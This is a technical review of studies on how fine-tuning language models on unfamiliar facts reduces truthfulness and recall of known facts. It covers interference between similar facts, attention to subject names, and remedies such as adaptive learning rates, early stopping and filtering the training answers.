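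The share of the truthfulness gain that was undone, U, is unknown because there is no score for Llama-3.1-8B before its training as an assistant. After training on 3,000 facts, the assistant model's MC1 score fell from 38.2 to 29.4. If the base model would have scored 29, this fall would have removed almost the whole gain, with U at about 0.96. If the base model would have scored 34, U would be about 2.1, and the fine-tuned model would be less truthful than the base model.

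### A gentler learning rate on a second model

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* tests whether a model can learn new facts without this loss. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model could not have known the answers beforehand. The answers are also correct only within the fiction, so they fit the claim less closely than the DBpedia facts do. The researchers measured learning with 400 reworded multiple-choice questions about the authors.

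They tested truthfulness with a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and hallucination detection with HaluEval, which shows the model a true answer and an invented one and asks which is invented. They also asked the model to state its confidence in its TruthfulQA answers from 0 to 100, and scored the result with the Brier score:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the stated confidence as a fraction, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The table shows the changes from the instruct model in points, next to the accuracy on the new facts, which was 53.5 per cent before training.

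| Method | Accuracy on new facts | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| Masking of high-loss tokens | 53.8 | −0.7 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |

Ordinary SFT reduced this model's truthfulness even more than it reduced Llama's. LoRA lowered the TruthfulQA score further than SFT did, although it lowered general benchmark scores somewhat less, so LoRA alone can't be relied on to protect truthfulness. Leaving the most surprising tokens out of training preserved nearly all of the model's original performance, but only because the model learned almost none of the new facts.

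FINCH, the method that the paper proposes, lowers the learning rate when the loss is high. The argument for it starts from a single update. Call the learning rate η, the gradient g and the loss on the current batch L. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by η times g, so for a network with bounded inputs and weights, the log-probability of any old answer can change by at most a constant times η‖g‖, plus a smaller term. The gradient depends on the gap between the probabilities that the model gives and the ones that the training data call for. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that gap to at most √(2L). A high loss therefore allows a large gradient, and the increase in the loss on old tasks in one step satisfies

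increase ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. With a fixed learning rate this limit is highest at the start of training, when the new facts are still unfamiliar. FINCH sets

η = κ / √L

so that the main term is C₁κ at every step, where κ is a number that the user chooses. A batch with a loss of 4.6 then gets about one seventh of the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 0.1. In practice FINCH uses a running average of the loss, to prevent sudden jumps, and never lets the rate exceed 0.00005. The training objective stays the same, so the model still learns from the difficult tokens.

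The derivation explains where the rule came from better than why it works. The inequality gives only an upper limit on how much the model can forget, and the actual amount may be far lower. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a larger gradient does not necessarily produce a larger step. Consistent with this, cutting the maximum gradient size to a hundredth of its usual value in the paper's own test reduced the average loss on four general benchmarks only from 9.6 points to 8.3.

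FINCH still did well in the experiments, avoiding 11.3 of the 13.9 points that SFT lost on TruthfulQA, or 81 per cent, with almost the same accuracy on the new facts. A low fixed learning rate also reduced the average loss on the general benchmarks to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8 per cent. The paper's headline figure of a 93 per cent reduction in forgetting is based on total losses on those general benchmarks over two models and three kinds of training data, and does not include truthfulness.

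FINCH helped less with stated confidence, avoiding only 38 per cent of the deterioration. The Brier score mixes confidence with accuracy. A model that always states 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. If its accuracy fell by 13.9 points and its confidence stayed the same, its Brier score would rise by about 11 points. Much of the 14.7-point rise after SFT could therefore come from extra wrong answers that the model stated as confidently as before.

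Training data other than new facts also had this effect. After SFT on chemistry questions, the Qwen model lost 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, and after SFT on instructions in Galician, a language spoken in north-western Spain, it lost 7.8. FINCH avoided all the loss from chemistry and about half the loss from Galician. HaluEval scores fell further after these two kinds of training than after training on the invented authors. Teaching new facts lowered TruthfulQA scores the most, but part of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning in general.

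General damage is also harder to rule out for Qwen than for Llama, because ordinary SFT on the invented-author data lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 19.6 points. The truthfulness tests cover only this one small model. The comparison again starts from an instruct model, which the paper's tables label "Base".

### The missing three-point measurement

No published study appears to have scored the same model before RLHF, after RLHF and after fine-tuning on trivia. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Llama model on factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset and found that it became less likely to admit ignorance, but their comparison also starts with the instruct model.

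*Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li and Lee, 2024) is the nearest substitute, though it uses a different kind of later training. Li and Lee further trained Llama-2-7b-chat, which had gone through SFT and RLHF, on a billion tokens of ordinary text in Traditional Chinese. They also scored the base model. MC2 here is the share of probability the model assigns to the true answers.

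| Measure | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA MC2, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| TruthfulQA MC2, Chinese translation | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 |
| Toxic outputs in English, per cent | 20.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 |

For the English test, U = (44.6 − 40.2) / (44.6 − 39.0), or about 0.79. The model lost roughly four fifths of the truthfulness it had gained from assistant training, but it kept nearly all of its improvement on toxic English text, and its MMLU score rose. On the Chinese translation of the test, U was only about 0.32.

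With LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0003, Li and Lee's model answered Chinese prompts in Chinese 91 per cent of the time, more often than the fully retrained model did, and its U on the English test was about 0.38. LoRA preserved truthfulness better than full training in this experiment but worse in the one with Qwen. The two experiments used different learning rates, data and trained layers, so neither establishes which method better preserves truthfulness when training on trivia.

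The fraction of 0.79 is a rough estimate because the gain was only 5.6 points, so an error of a point or two in any score would change it considerably. The chat model's gain also combines the effects of SFT and RLHF. Most importantly, a billion tokens of running text have little in common with a few thousand short questions and answers.

Getting the corresponding figure for Pletenev and colleagues' trivia experiment would take little work. Meta has published the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which only needs to be scored with the software they used.

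## How training on unknown facts makes a model wrong about known ones

Training on ten new facts made Llama 3.1 Instruct wrong about hundreds of facts that it had always got right. Research on such losses began in 2024, and the main experiments all start from base models. They show how SFT on trivia damages what a model learned in pretraining, but they don't directly test whether truthfulness gained from RLHF survives.

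The suspicion is older than the experiments. By 2023 John Schulman, one of the developers of InstructGPT, and several other researchers had suggested that SFT on facts a model doesn't know teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran what they believe was the first controlled test of this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

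The test requires a way to tell which facts a model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-M, a base model from Google, and EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions such as "Where is Paris located?" made from entries in the public database Wikidata. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind. For every prompt they collected one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. Their method, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), uses these answers to sort the facts into four classes.

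| Class | Rule | Share of the dataset | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The greedy answer is right with all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | The greedy answer is right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | The greedy answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
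| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

An answer counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly, so SLiCK can label a fact unknown when the model gives the right answer in different words. The researchers checked 100 rejected answers by hand and found that 90 were wrong. After fine-tuning, the model answered at most 3.2 per cent of the unknown test questions correctly, which also supports the unknown label.

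They then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with the same mix of 12 kinds of question, and varied only the share of unknown facts. The roughly 10,500 test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. Unless the training data contained "I don't know", a drop in accuracy on this test therefore means the model gave more false answers about things it had known.

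### Why the damage comes late

The model learned the known training facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when it could reproduce most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest of the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. This may explain why the model learns known answers faster than unknown ones. Because it already holds the known answers, one change in how it responds to questions can help with thousands of them at once, but it has to memorize each unknown answer separately. Each unknown fact tends to produce a larger update to the weights, but these updates probably go in many different directions.

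Early stopping, or ending training when held-out accuracy peaks, avoided nearly all the harm. At that point, a model trained on a mix of known and unknown facts did about as well as one trained on the same set without the unknown facts. After 50 passes, when the models had memorized everything, the model trained on the mix did clearly worse, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Models trained only on known facts lost very little between the early stop and the fiftieth pass, so long training alone doesn't explain the gap.

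The researchers summarized the relationship with a linear regression, fitted to measurements after every pass in all the runs:

accuracy = β₀ + β_kn · (N_kn / |D|) + β_unk · (N_unk / |D|)

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned so far. The estimates, in percentage points, were 36.9 for β₀, 7.3 for β_kn and −8.3 for β_unk, with an R² of 0.86. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it.

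Suppose half of the training facts are unknown. The formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6 per cent, when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4 per cent once it has learned both. The measured accuracy for this mixture was 43.0 per cent at the early stop and 38.8 per cent after 50 passes. The formula is about two points too low at both stages, but it correctly predicts the size of the fall. Its R² probably overstates its precision, since successive passes of the same run are not independent measurements.

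The model did badly on the facts it knew best, but this is not visible in the average. The next table gives percentage accuracy at the early stop and after 50 passes for training sets each drawn from a single class.

| Training facts | All test questions | Highly known test facts | Maybe known test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
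| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |

After memorizing 6,142 unknown facts, the model got 44 per cent of its highly known facts wrong, although it had answered them all correctly with all ten prompts before fine-tuning. Training on weakly known facts also did harm. The best training set contained "maybe known" facts, so a developer who keeps only the easiest questions loses about three points of accuracy for no benefit.

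Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data. On seven new kinds, such as who founded a company, β_kn was 3.2 and β_unk was −3.0, and the largest drop was about six points, compared with 14 on the familiar kinds. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to answer without grounds in general. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), which also sorts facts with SLiCK, instead attributes the loss to interference between stored facts.

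In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced the answers to the unknown half of the training set with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Correct answers fell from 43 to about 36 per cent of all questions, but false answers fell from 57 to about 22 per cent. Accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8 per cent after 50 passes, so unknown questions seem harmless when the model isn't trained to answer them.

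The experiment covers one base model and short factual questions, and it doesn't measure resistance to popular misconceptions. Its results don't fully explain why Llama 3.1 Instruct's TruthfulQA scores fell, because even training on examples that model already knew seemed to lower the score.

### Learning to ignore the subject's name

SLiCK's unknown class may contain some facts that never appeared in pretraining and others that the model saw but stored weakly. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) isolated the second case in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They pretrained a small model on invented facts, some of which appeared far more often than others, and then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. Every fact in the fine-tuning data and the test had appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10 per cent better accuracy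 than fine-tuning on the rarest. The gap remained even when the model could reproduce all the facts in their original format, and it shrank with more pretraining. Fine-tuning on weakly stored facts can therefore lower accuracy even when none of them are new to the model.

One explanation is that the model learns a shortcut. When asked for a person's occupation, the model can use what it has stored about that name, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation such as "actor". Fine-tuning on questions about obscure people favours the shortcut, because the model has stored little about their names that would help it answer correctly.

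Ghosal and colleagues prove that this can happen in a transformer with a single layer. Attention is the step in which a transformer computes how much each token of the input contributes to the output. In their simplified model, the input has one token s for the subject and one token p for the type of question, and the score of a possible answer a is

score(a) = α · v(s, a) + (1 − α) · v(p, a)

where α is the share of attention on the subject, and v(s, a) and v(p, a) are the amounts that the two tokens contribute to that answer. For the right answer, the researchers call v(s, a) the fact's salience, and they prove that it grows with the number of times the fact appears in pretraining.

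As an invented example, suppose the name of a little-known geologist contributes 4 to "geologist" and 0 to "actor", and the question type contributes 0 to "geologist" and 3 to "actor". With α at 0.5, "geologist" scores 2 and "actor" scores 1.5. With α at 0.3, "geologist" scores 1.2 and "actor" scores 2.1, so the model answers wrongly although the stored fact has not changed. For a famous geologist whose name contributed 10, "geologist" would still score higher, at 3 to 2.1. As attention to names weakens, the model therefore gets less familiar facts wrong first.

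The subject token and the question-type token each favour the right answer over the model's current predictions to some degree, and fine-tuning changes α in proportion to the difference (subject minus question type). If the question-type token favours the right answer more strongly, as it does for an obscure actor, the update moves attention away from the name. Since all occupation questions share the same type token, this weakens attention to every name in such questions. Training on well-known people strengthens it.

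The researchers tested this prediction on real models with a dataset called PopQA. They kept only questions whose answer was the most common for its type of question (the USA, soccer or actor) and split them into a more popular and a less popular half, so the two training sets had the same answers and differed only in how well known the subjects were. The test used questions with other answers, so a model that had just learned to reply "actor" would fail it. Accuracy was 44.5 per cent after training on popular subjects and 37.4 per cent after training on obscure ones. The two versions did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions but differed on less popular ones, as the theory predicts. In Llama-7B, attention to the subject's name was also weaker after training on obscure subjects.

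Without fine-tuning or sample questions, accuracy on this test was only 20.1 per cent, so training on obscure facts still helped overall. Part of that improvement probably came from learning the answer format. The experiment shows that obscure facts make worse training data than popular ones, but not that they make a model worse than it was before.

The same difference appeared in more ordinary training data. On history questions from MMLU, with familiarity measured by the model's own loss, training on the more familiar half gave an accuracy of 61.4 per cent for Llama-7B and 68.7 for Mistral-7B, compared with 55.6 and 59.4 for the less familiar half. Training on all the questions gave 58.8 and 67.4, slightly worse than training on the more familiar half alone. On PopQA and EntityQuestions, training on a random half did nearly as well as training on the most popular half, which suggests that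 some familiar examples offset much of the harm. Ghosal and colleagues used base models to keep the effects of earlier fine-tuning out of the comparison.

### Attention to names, and a repair at the end of training

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the same mechanism with tighter control over what the model knew. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through further pretraining on reworded biographies, and kept the other 1,000 unknown. They then used half of the known people for training and half for testing.

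The comparison model went through SFT only on questions about known people. In each of four other versions, the questions about one kind of fact, such as birth years, were all about unknown people. Accuracy on that kind of question fell from an average of 54 per cent to 25 per cent, even though the model had learned all the test facts. Accuracy on the other three kinds fell by only about 1.5 points, probably because the training data still contained known facts of those kinds. On a separate test of real facts from Wikidata, accuracy fell from 19.9 per cent to between 14.3 and 17.9 per cent.

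The damage depended heavily on whether known facts of the same kind remained in the data. When the researchers replaced some of the known birth years with unknown ones and kept the rest, accuracy fell gradually until the unknown ones dominated. When they also removed the remaining known ones, even a few unknown birth years caused severe losses in accuracy. A developer who adds a few new facts of a kind the data doesn't otherwise cover may therefore do more damage than their number suggests.

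These losses appeared after three passes over the data. The researchers note that 20 passes let the model learn most of the unknown facts, which implies that three leave many unlearned. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that unknown facts do PaLM 2-M little harm until it learns them. The two studies used different models and data, and they also ended training differently. Gekhman and colleagues stopped when held-out accuracy peaked, while Dang and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of passes. A short training run may offer less protection than checking accuracy during training.

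The researchers measured attention to the tokens of the person's name at the moment when the model begins its answer. As the share of unknown facts rose, attention to the name fell along with accuracy. To test whether one causes the other, they added a penalty to the training loss,

L = L_SFT + 25 · L_KL

where L_KL is the KL divergence between the outputs of the attention layers before and after training. The penalty substantially reduced the loss of accuracy both on the affected kind of question and on the real facts. They conclude that shifts in attention are a key contributing factor.

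The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. On the real facts, accuracy improved with the penalty even though attention to names fell further than without it, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation there. A strong penalty on changes to the attention layers may also protect old knowledge simply by limiting how much the model changes. However, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.67 per cent in a model trained only on known facts.

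The researchers propose a fix called KnownPatch, which places known facts at the end of training. They trained a model on unknown facts of all four kinds, with known facts as the last 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the data, and compared it with a model trained on the same examples in random order. With 20 per cent, KnownPatch nearly matched a model trained only on known facts, and slightly outperformed it on real facts. Even 5 per cent gave much higher accuracy than the shuffled data. KnownPatch also helped with a kind of fact that was missing from the known examples.

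KnownPatch needs only a small set of questions that the model can already answer. But a developer who wants the model to learn new facts would have to check that this last stage of training doesn't erase them. The experiments measure how well the model recalls facts, so they don't show that KnownPatch would prevent a drop in its TruthfulQA score.

The damage spreads more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. Training on unknown facts in one reasoning task lowered accuracy by 25.6 per cent on that task, by 16.6 per cent on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 per cent on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Trivia sets that reuse a few templates thousands of times may therefore do the most harm to questions phrased in the same way.

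### More accurate biographies, less accurate models

Training on longer texts can cause this problem too. In a pilot experiment, *FLAME* fine-tuned the base model Llama-2 7B to write biographies, using 500 people for training and 183 for testing. It scored the results with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and gives the percentage that a reference source supports. The base model wrote one set of training biographies on its own and another with access to retrieved documents, which made those biographies much more accurate.

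| Model | Training biographies | FActScore | Correct / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieval | – | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT | The model's own | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT | Written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO | The model's own, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO | Retrieval preferred to the model's own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

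The model trained on the more accurate biographies scored 35.7 for accuracy, against 37.9 for the model trained on the less accurate ones. It made about two more false claims per biography and almost the same number of correct ones. The researchers think the retrieved documents contained facts that the model didn't know, so training on them encouraged it to produce unfamiliar details without a source. A 2.2-point difference on 183 biographies is small, and the SFT comparison would be weak evidence on its own.

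Preference training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model less factual, and in this experiment DPO did so much more than SFT. When the preferred biography came from retrieval and the rejected one from the model itself, FActScore fell to 23.5, with 11 more false claims per biography than after SFT on the retrieved versions. This experiment also started from a base model, so it doesn't show how later trivia training can undo the truthfulness gained from RLHF.

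### Limiting the training answers to known facts

If answers beyond the model's knowledge cause the harm, removing them should prevent it. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stick to What You Know*, using 3,468 prompts with human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset. They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B, and compared several ways of adapting the answers.

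In the first method, Evidence Rewrite, the base model writes an answer. A second model splits this answer into claims, checks each one against Wikipedia, and writes a new answer from the supported claims. Prompts that don't call for factual knowledge keep their human-written answers.

Recall Rewrite tests whether the base model can recall each claim in the human answer. A stronger model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that confirms it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen, about 79 per cent of the claims that required knowledge passed the test.

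The researchers asked the fine-tuned models about 500 varied subjects from a test called WildHalu and asked them to write biographies of 500 people. The table shows the percentage of Qwen's claims that the evidence supported and the number of times it refused to answer.

| Training answers | WildHalu: supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
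| Human answers, unchanged | 76.6 | 2 | 36.0 | 4 |
| *FLAME* method | 73.0 | 6 | 34.0 | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1 | 1 | 42.3 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2 | 55 | 56.2 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite reduced false claims the most, but largely by making the model write less. In the biographies, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The model refused to write about half of the biographies. Becker and colleagues found that almost all of these refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model had made false claims, although on WildHalu the model also refused some well-known subjects. With OLMo, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 77.9 to 82.7 per cent on WildHalu and from 37.3 to 47.3 per cent in the biographies.

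The method from *FLAME*, which trains on the model's own answers to factual prompts, did no better than ordinary SFT. Those answers include false claims, which training can reinforce. Evidence Rewrite removes many of these claims, which probably explains its better results.

These comparisons change several things at once, so the researchers also varied only the share of known claims among those that required knowledge. All three training sets had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. In the biographies, 51.8 per cent of claims were supported after training on known claims only, 39.5 per cent with an equal mix, and 39.1 per cent with unknown claims only. Replacing half of the known claims caused nearly all of the drop, so the effect was far from linear, unlike the one in PaLM 2-M. The answers in the known-only set were somewhat longer, and the researchers could not rule out that this contributed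 to the difference.

The number of refusals changed even more, from 214 after training on only known claims to 13 with the mix and 4 with only unknown claims, even though the training data contained the same number of refusals each time. A few hundred examples of declining to answer apparently had little effect when the other examples trained the model to state things it didn't know.

The TruthfulQA multiple-choice score was 54.4 after ordinary SFT, 55.5 with Recall Rewrite and 52.2 with Evidence Rewrite, and differences this small could be noise. Removing unknown claims from the training data greatly reduced invented details about people and things, but it made no clear difference to how often the model preferred a popular misconception.

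## Whether the loss comes from interference between similar facts

Memorizing new facts makes a model wrong about old ones, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* compares three explanations. The network may run out of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Training may teach the model to answer even when it has no basis for an answer. Or new facts may interfere with old facts that the network represents in a similar way. The results favour interference, at least for facts that the model knew well before fine-tuning.

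### The loss and its control

Kaplan and colleagues recreated Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with a public base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and about 8,000 questions. Half were about facts well known to the model, as measured by SLiCK's repeated questioning, and half were about facts unknown to it. Each question was about a place's country, a capital, an artwork's language or an artwork's country of origin. The researchers tested the model on other facts of the same four kinds that were also well known to it but left out of training.

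Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at about 93 per cent early in training, when the model had picked up the question format. It then fell to 78 per cent while the model learned 95 per cent of the unknown facts. A control model trained only on known facts ended at 95.8 per cent. Its training data had the same format and the same kind of short answers, so the loss must come from the unknown facts.

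Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less securely. On those it answered correctly with only some prompts, accuracy fell from about 64 to 43 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in the control. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 85 to 86 per cent on the well-known facts after ordinary SFT and 95 to 97 per cent after training on known facts only.

Training only on known facts reduced accuracy on the weakly known facts from about 16 per cent to 5, whereas training on the mixed set left it at about 14. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that practice on easy facts makes the harder ones less accessible.

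### A million invented places

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight, so a model with 1.5 billion weights has room for about three billion bits. If there are about 200 countries to choose from, the answer to "Which country is this place in?" carries fewer than eight bits, and the answers to a million such questions would take up well under 1 per cent of the total. But pretraining may already have filled most of the space, so the estimate alone doesn't settle whether the capacity explanation is right.

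Kaplan and colleagues invented up to a million places and assigned each one a real country. They made one set of names by recombining pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" for the other. The question wording, countries and training procedure were the same for both sets. In every run, the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90 per cent of the known training questions correctly.

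Training on the name-like places lowered the model's held-out accuracy by several points even when there were few of them, and by 39 points at a million facts. Training on the identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every size from 1,000 to 1,000,000 facts.

This is strong evidence against capacity as the cause here, since the model had room for a million extra facts when their subjects were identifiers. Capacity can still matter in other cases. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that models pretrained close to their storage limit could not store new information without overwriting information they had already stored.

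The case against learned behaviour is weaker. Both sets train the model to state answers it had no grounds for, so a general habit of guessing should do equal damage in both. The comparison rules out that general habit, but the model could still learn a narrower habit of guessing about things that look like place names. Questions about "Loc_fcfb46ee" might never teach it to guess about Milan.

The experiment with invented places also complicates the idea that new facts do damage by weakening attention to the subject's name. Dang and colleagues found that such damage spreads to questions with similar wording. But the experiment's questions about identifiers had the same wording as the test questions, apart from the name, and did little harm. So similar wording is not enough to spread the damage, and the names matter too.

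To check whether the loss depends on the degree of similarity, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. They then measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for each kind of name and its vectors for real cities, before any fine-tuning. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

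| Subject of the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Loss after 10,000 facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rose with similarity at every step, and changing the answers made little difference. When the researchers replaced the countries in the answers with invented country names or with identifiers, the loss was still 38 to 41 points for a million name-like places and about 4 points for a million identifiers.

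### Why a new fact disturbs a similar old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with an associative memory, a simple system that returns a stored answer when given a key. They follow *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), which treats a transformer's weights in this way. The key k is the network's internal vector for a subject, such as Milan, and each possible answer y has a vector u. The memory W is the sum of all stored pairs:

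W = Σ u(answer of x) · k(x)ᵀ

To answer a question about subject x, the model computes a score for every possible answer and picks the highest:

score(y, x) = u(y)ᵀ · W · k(x)

Fine-tuning on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, lowers the loss −log p(a). The scores become probabilities through the softmax function, and the gradient of this loss has a simple form. It raises the score of the right answer in proportion to 1 − p(a) and lowers the score of every other answer y in proportion to p(y). One step with learning rate η therefore adds

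ΔW = η · (u(a) − ū) · k(j)ᵀ

where ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The effect on an old subject h follows by putting k(h) into the formula for the score:

change in score(y, h) = η · u(y)ᵀ(u(a) − ū) · k(j)ᵀk(h)

The last factor, k(j)ᵀk(h), is the only part of the formula that depends on the old fact. It measures the overlap of the two keys and equals their cosine similarity if both have length one. A new fact pushes the memory towards its own answer, and this push affects each old subject in proportion to the overlap.

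The following vectors are invented, and the learning rate of 1 is far too high for real training. Suppose Italy and Greece are the only possible answers, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the memory holds only the fact that Milan is in Italy. Let the keys be

- Milan: (1, 0)
- Bergadena: (0.8, 0.6)
- Loc_fcfb46ee: (0.1, 0.995)

Before fine-tuning, Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. Bergadena's key resembles Milan's, so Bergadena scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, which gives probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. Fine-tuning then adds the fact that Bergadena is in Greece, for which u(Greece) − ū is (−0.69, 0.69). Because Milan's overlap with Bergadena is 0.8, Milan's score for Italy falls by 0.55 to 0.45 and its score for Greece rises to 0.55, so the model now places Milan in Greece.

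If the new fact is instead that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece, the model initially gives Italy a probability of 0.52, and the push is 0.52 in each direction. That push is three quarters as strong as the one for Bergadena, but the overlap with Milan is only 0.1. Milan's scores become 0.95 for Italy and 0.05 for Greece, so the model still answers Italy for Milan. The model has learned the new fact in both cases.

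The account also explains why the control was stable. If the model already gives the right answer a probability near 1, ū nearly equals u(a), so the update is close to zero regardless of the overlap.

When a model learns many facts, their pushes go towards different answers and partly cancel, but random variation builds up. Kaplan and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the disturbance to an old fact is at most a constant times η²S/d. Here d is the length of the key vectors, and S is the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old one. Let m be the margin by which the right answer led before fine-tuning. The chance of forgetting then rises as the following ratio falls:

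m / (η · √(S/d))

If interference causes the loss, facts with a small margin should be lost first, which is consistent with the larger losses among less securely known facts. A higher learning rate should increase the loss. Training on more new facts should too, but only to the extent that their keys overlap with those of old facts.

This account correctly ranks the four kinds of name in the table but does not predict the sizes of the losses. Putting the measured similarities into the formula gives an S of about 5,000 for 10,000 recombined names and about 200,000 for a million identifiers, so the identifiers should do far more damage. In fact, the model lost at most 4 points from the identifiers and 10.3 from the names. The derivation also assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that none of these is the answer to the old fact. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their data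 break both assumptions because countries repeat.

### Hidden facts and erased facts

One likely reason for the mismatch is that much of the measured similarity is common to all keys. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separate this common part from the rest. In their version of the associative memory, each key is

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

where μ is the same for every fact, e is specific to one fact, and α is the weight of the common part. Fine-tuning moves the internal states of all old facts together through μ. If the new answers all lie in a part of the vocabulary that the old answers don't use, this shift makes the old answers lose to the new ones. If the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, the pushes mostly cancel. Identifiers paired with many different countries could therefore have a fairly high similarity to real cities and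 still do little harm. Overlap between the specific parts of the keys causes slower damage that varies from fact to fact.

The common shift stops the model from recalling facts but doesn't erase them. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on invented people with randomly assigned companies, cities, countries and languages, and tracked its recall of real facts it already knew. That recall collapsed before the model had learned almost any of the new facts, recovered as it learned them, and later declined slowly. Since the training data never repeated the old facts, the model must have kept them throughout the collapse.

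In a second run, the new facts were about real products whose manufacturers the model had not learned, and recall of the old facts never recovered. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the hints a product gives about its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker. These hints keep the common shift useful for the new facts, so training never reverses it. Ordinary trivia often contains such hints. But subtracting one direction from the update to each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, while subtracting a random direction of the same size changed nothing. A wrong answer after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the fact.

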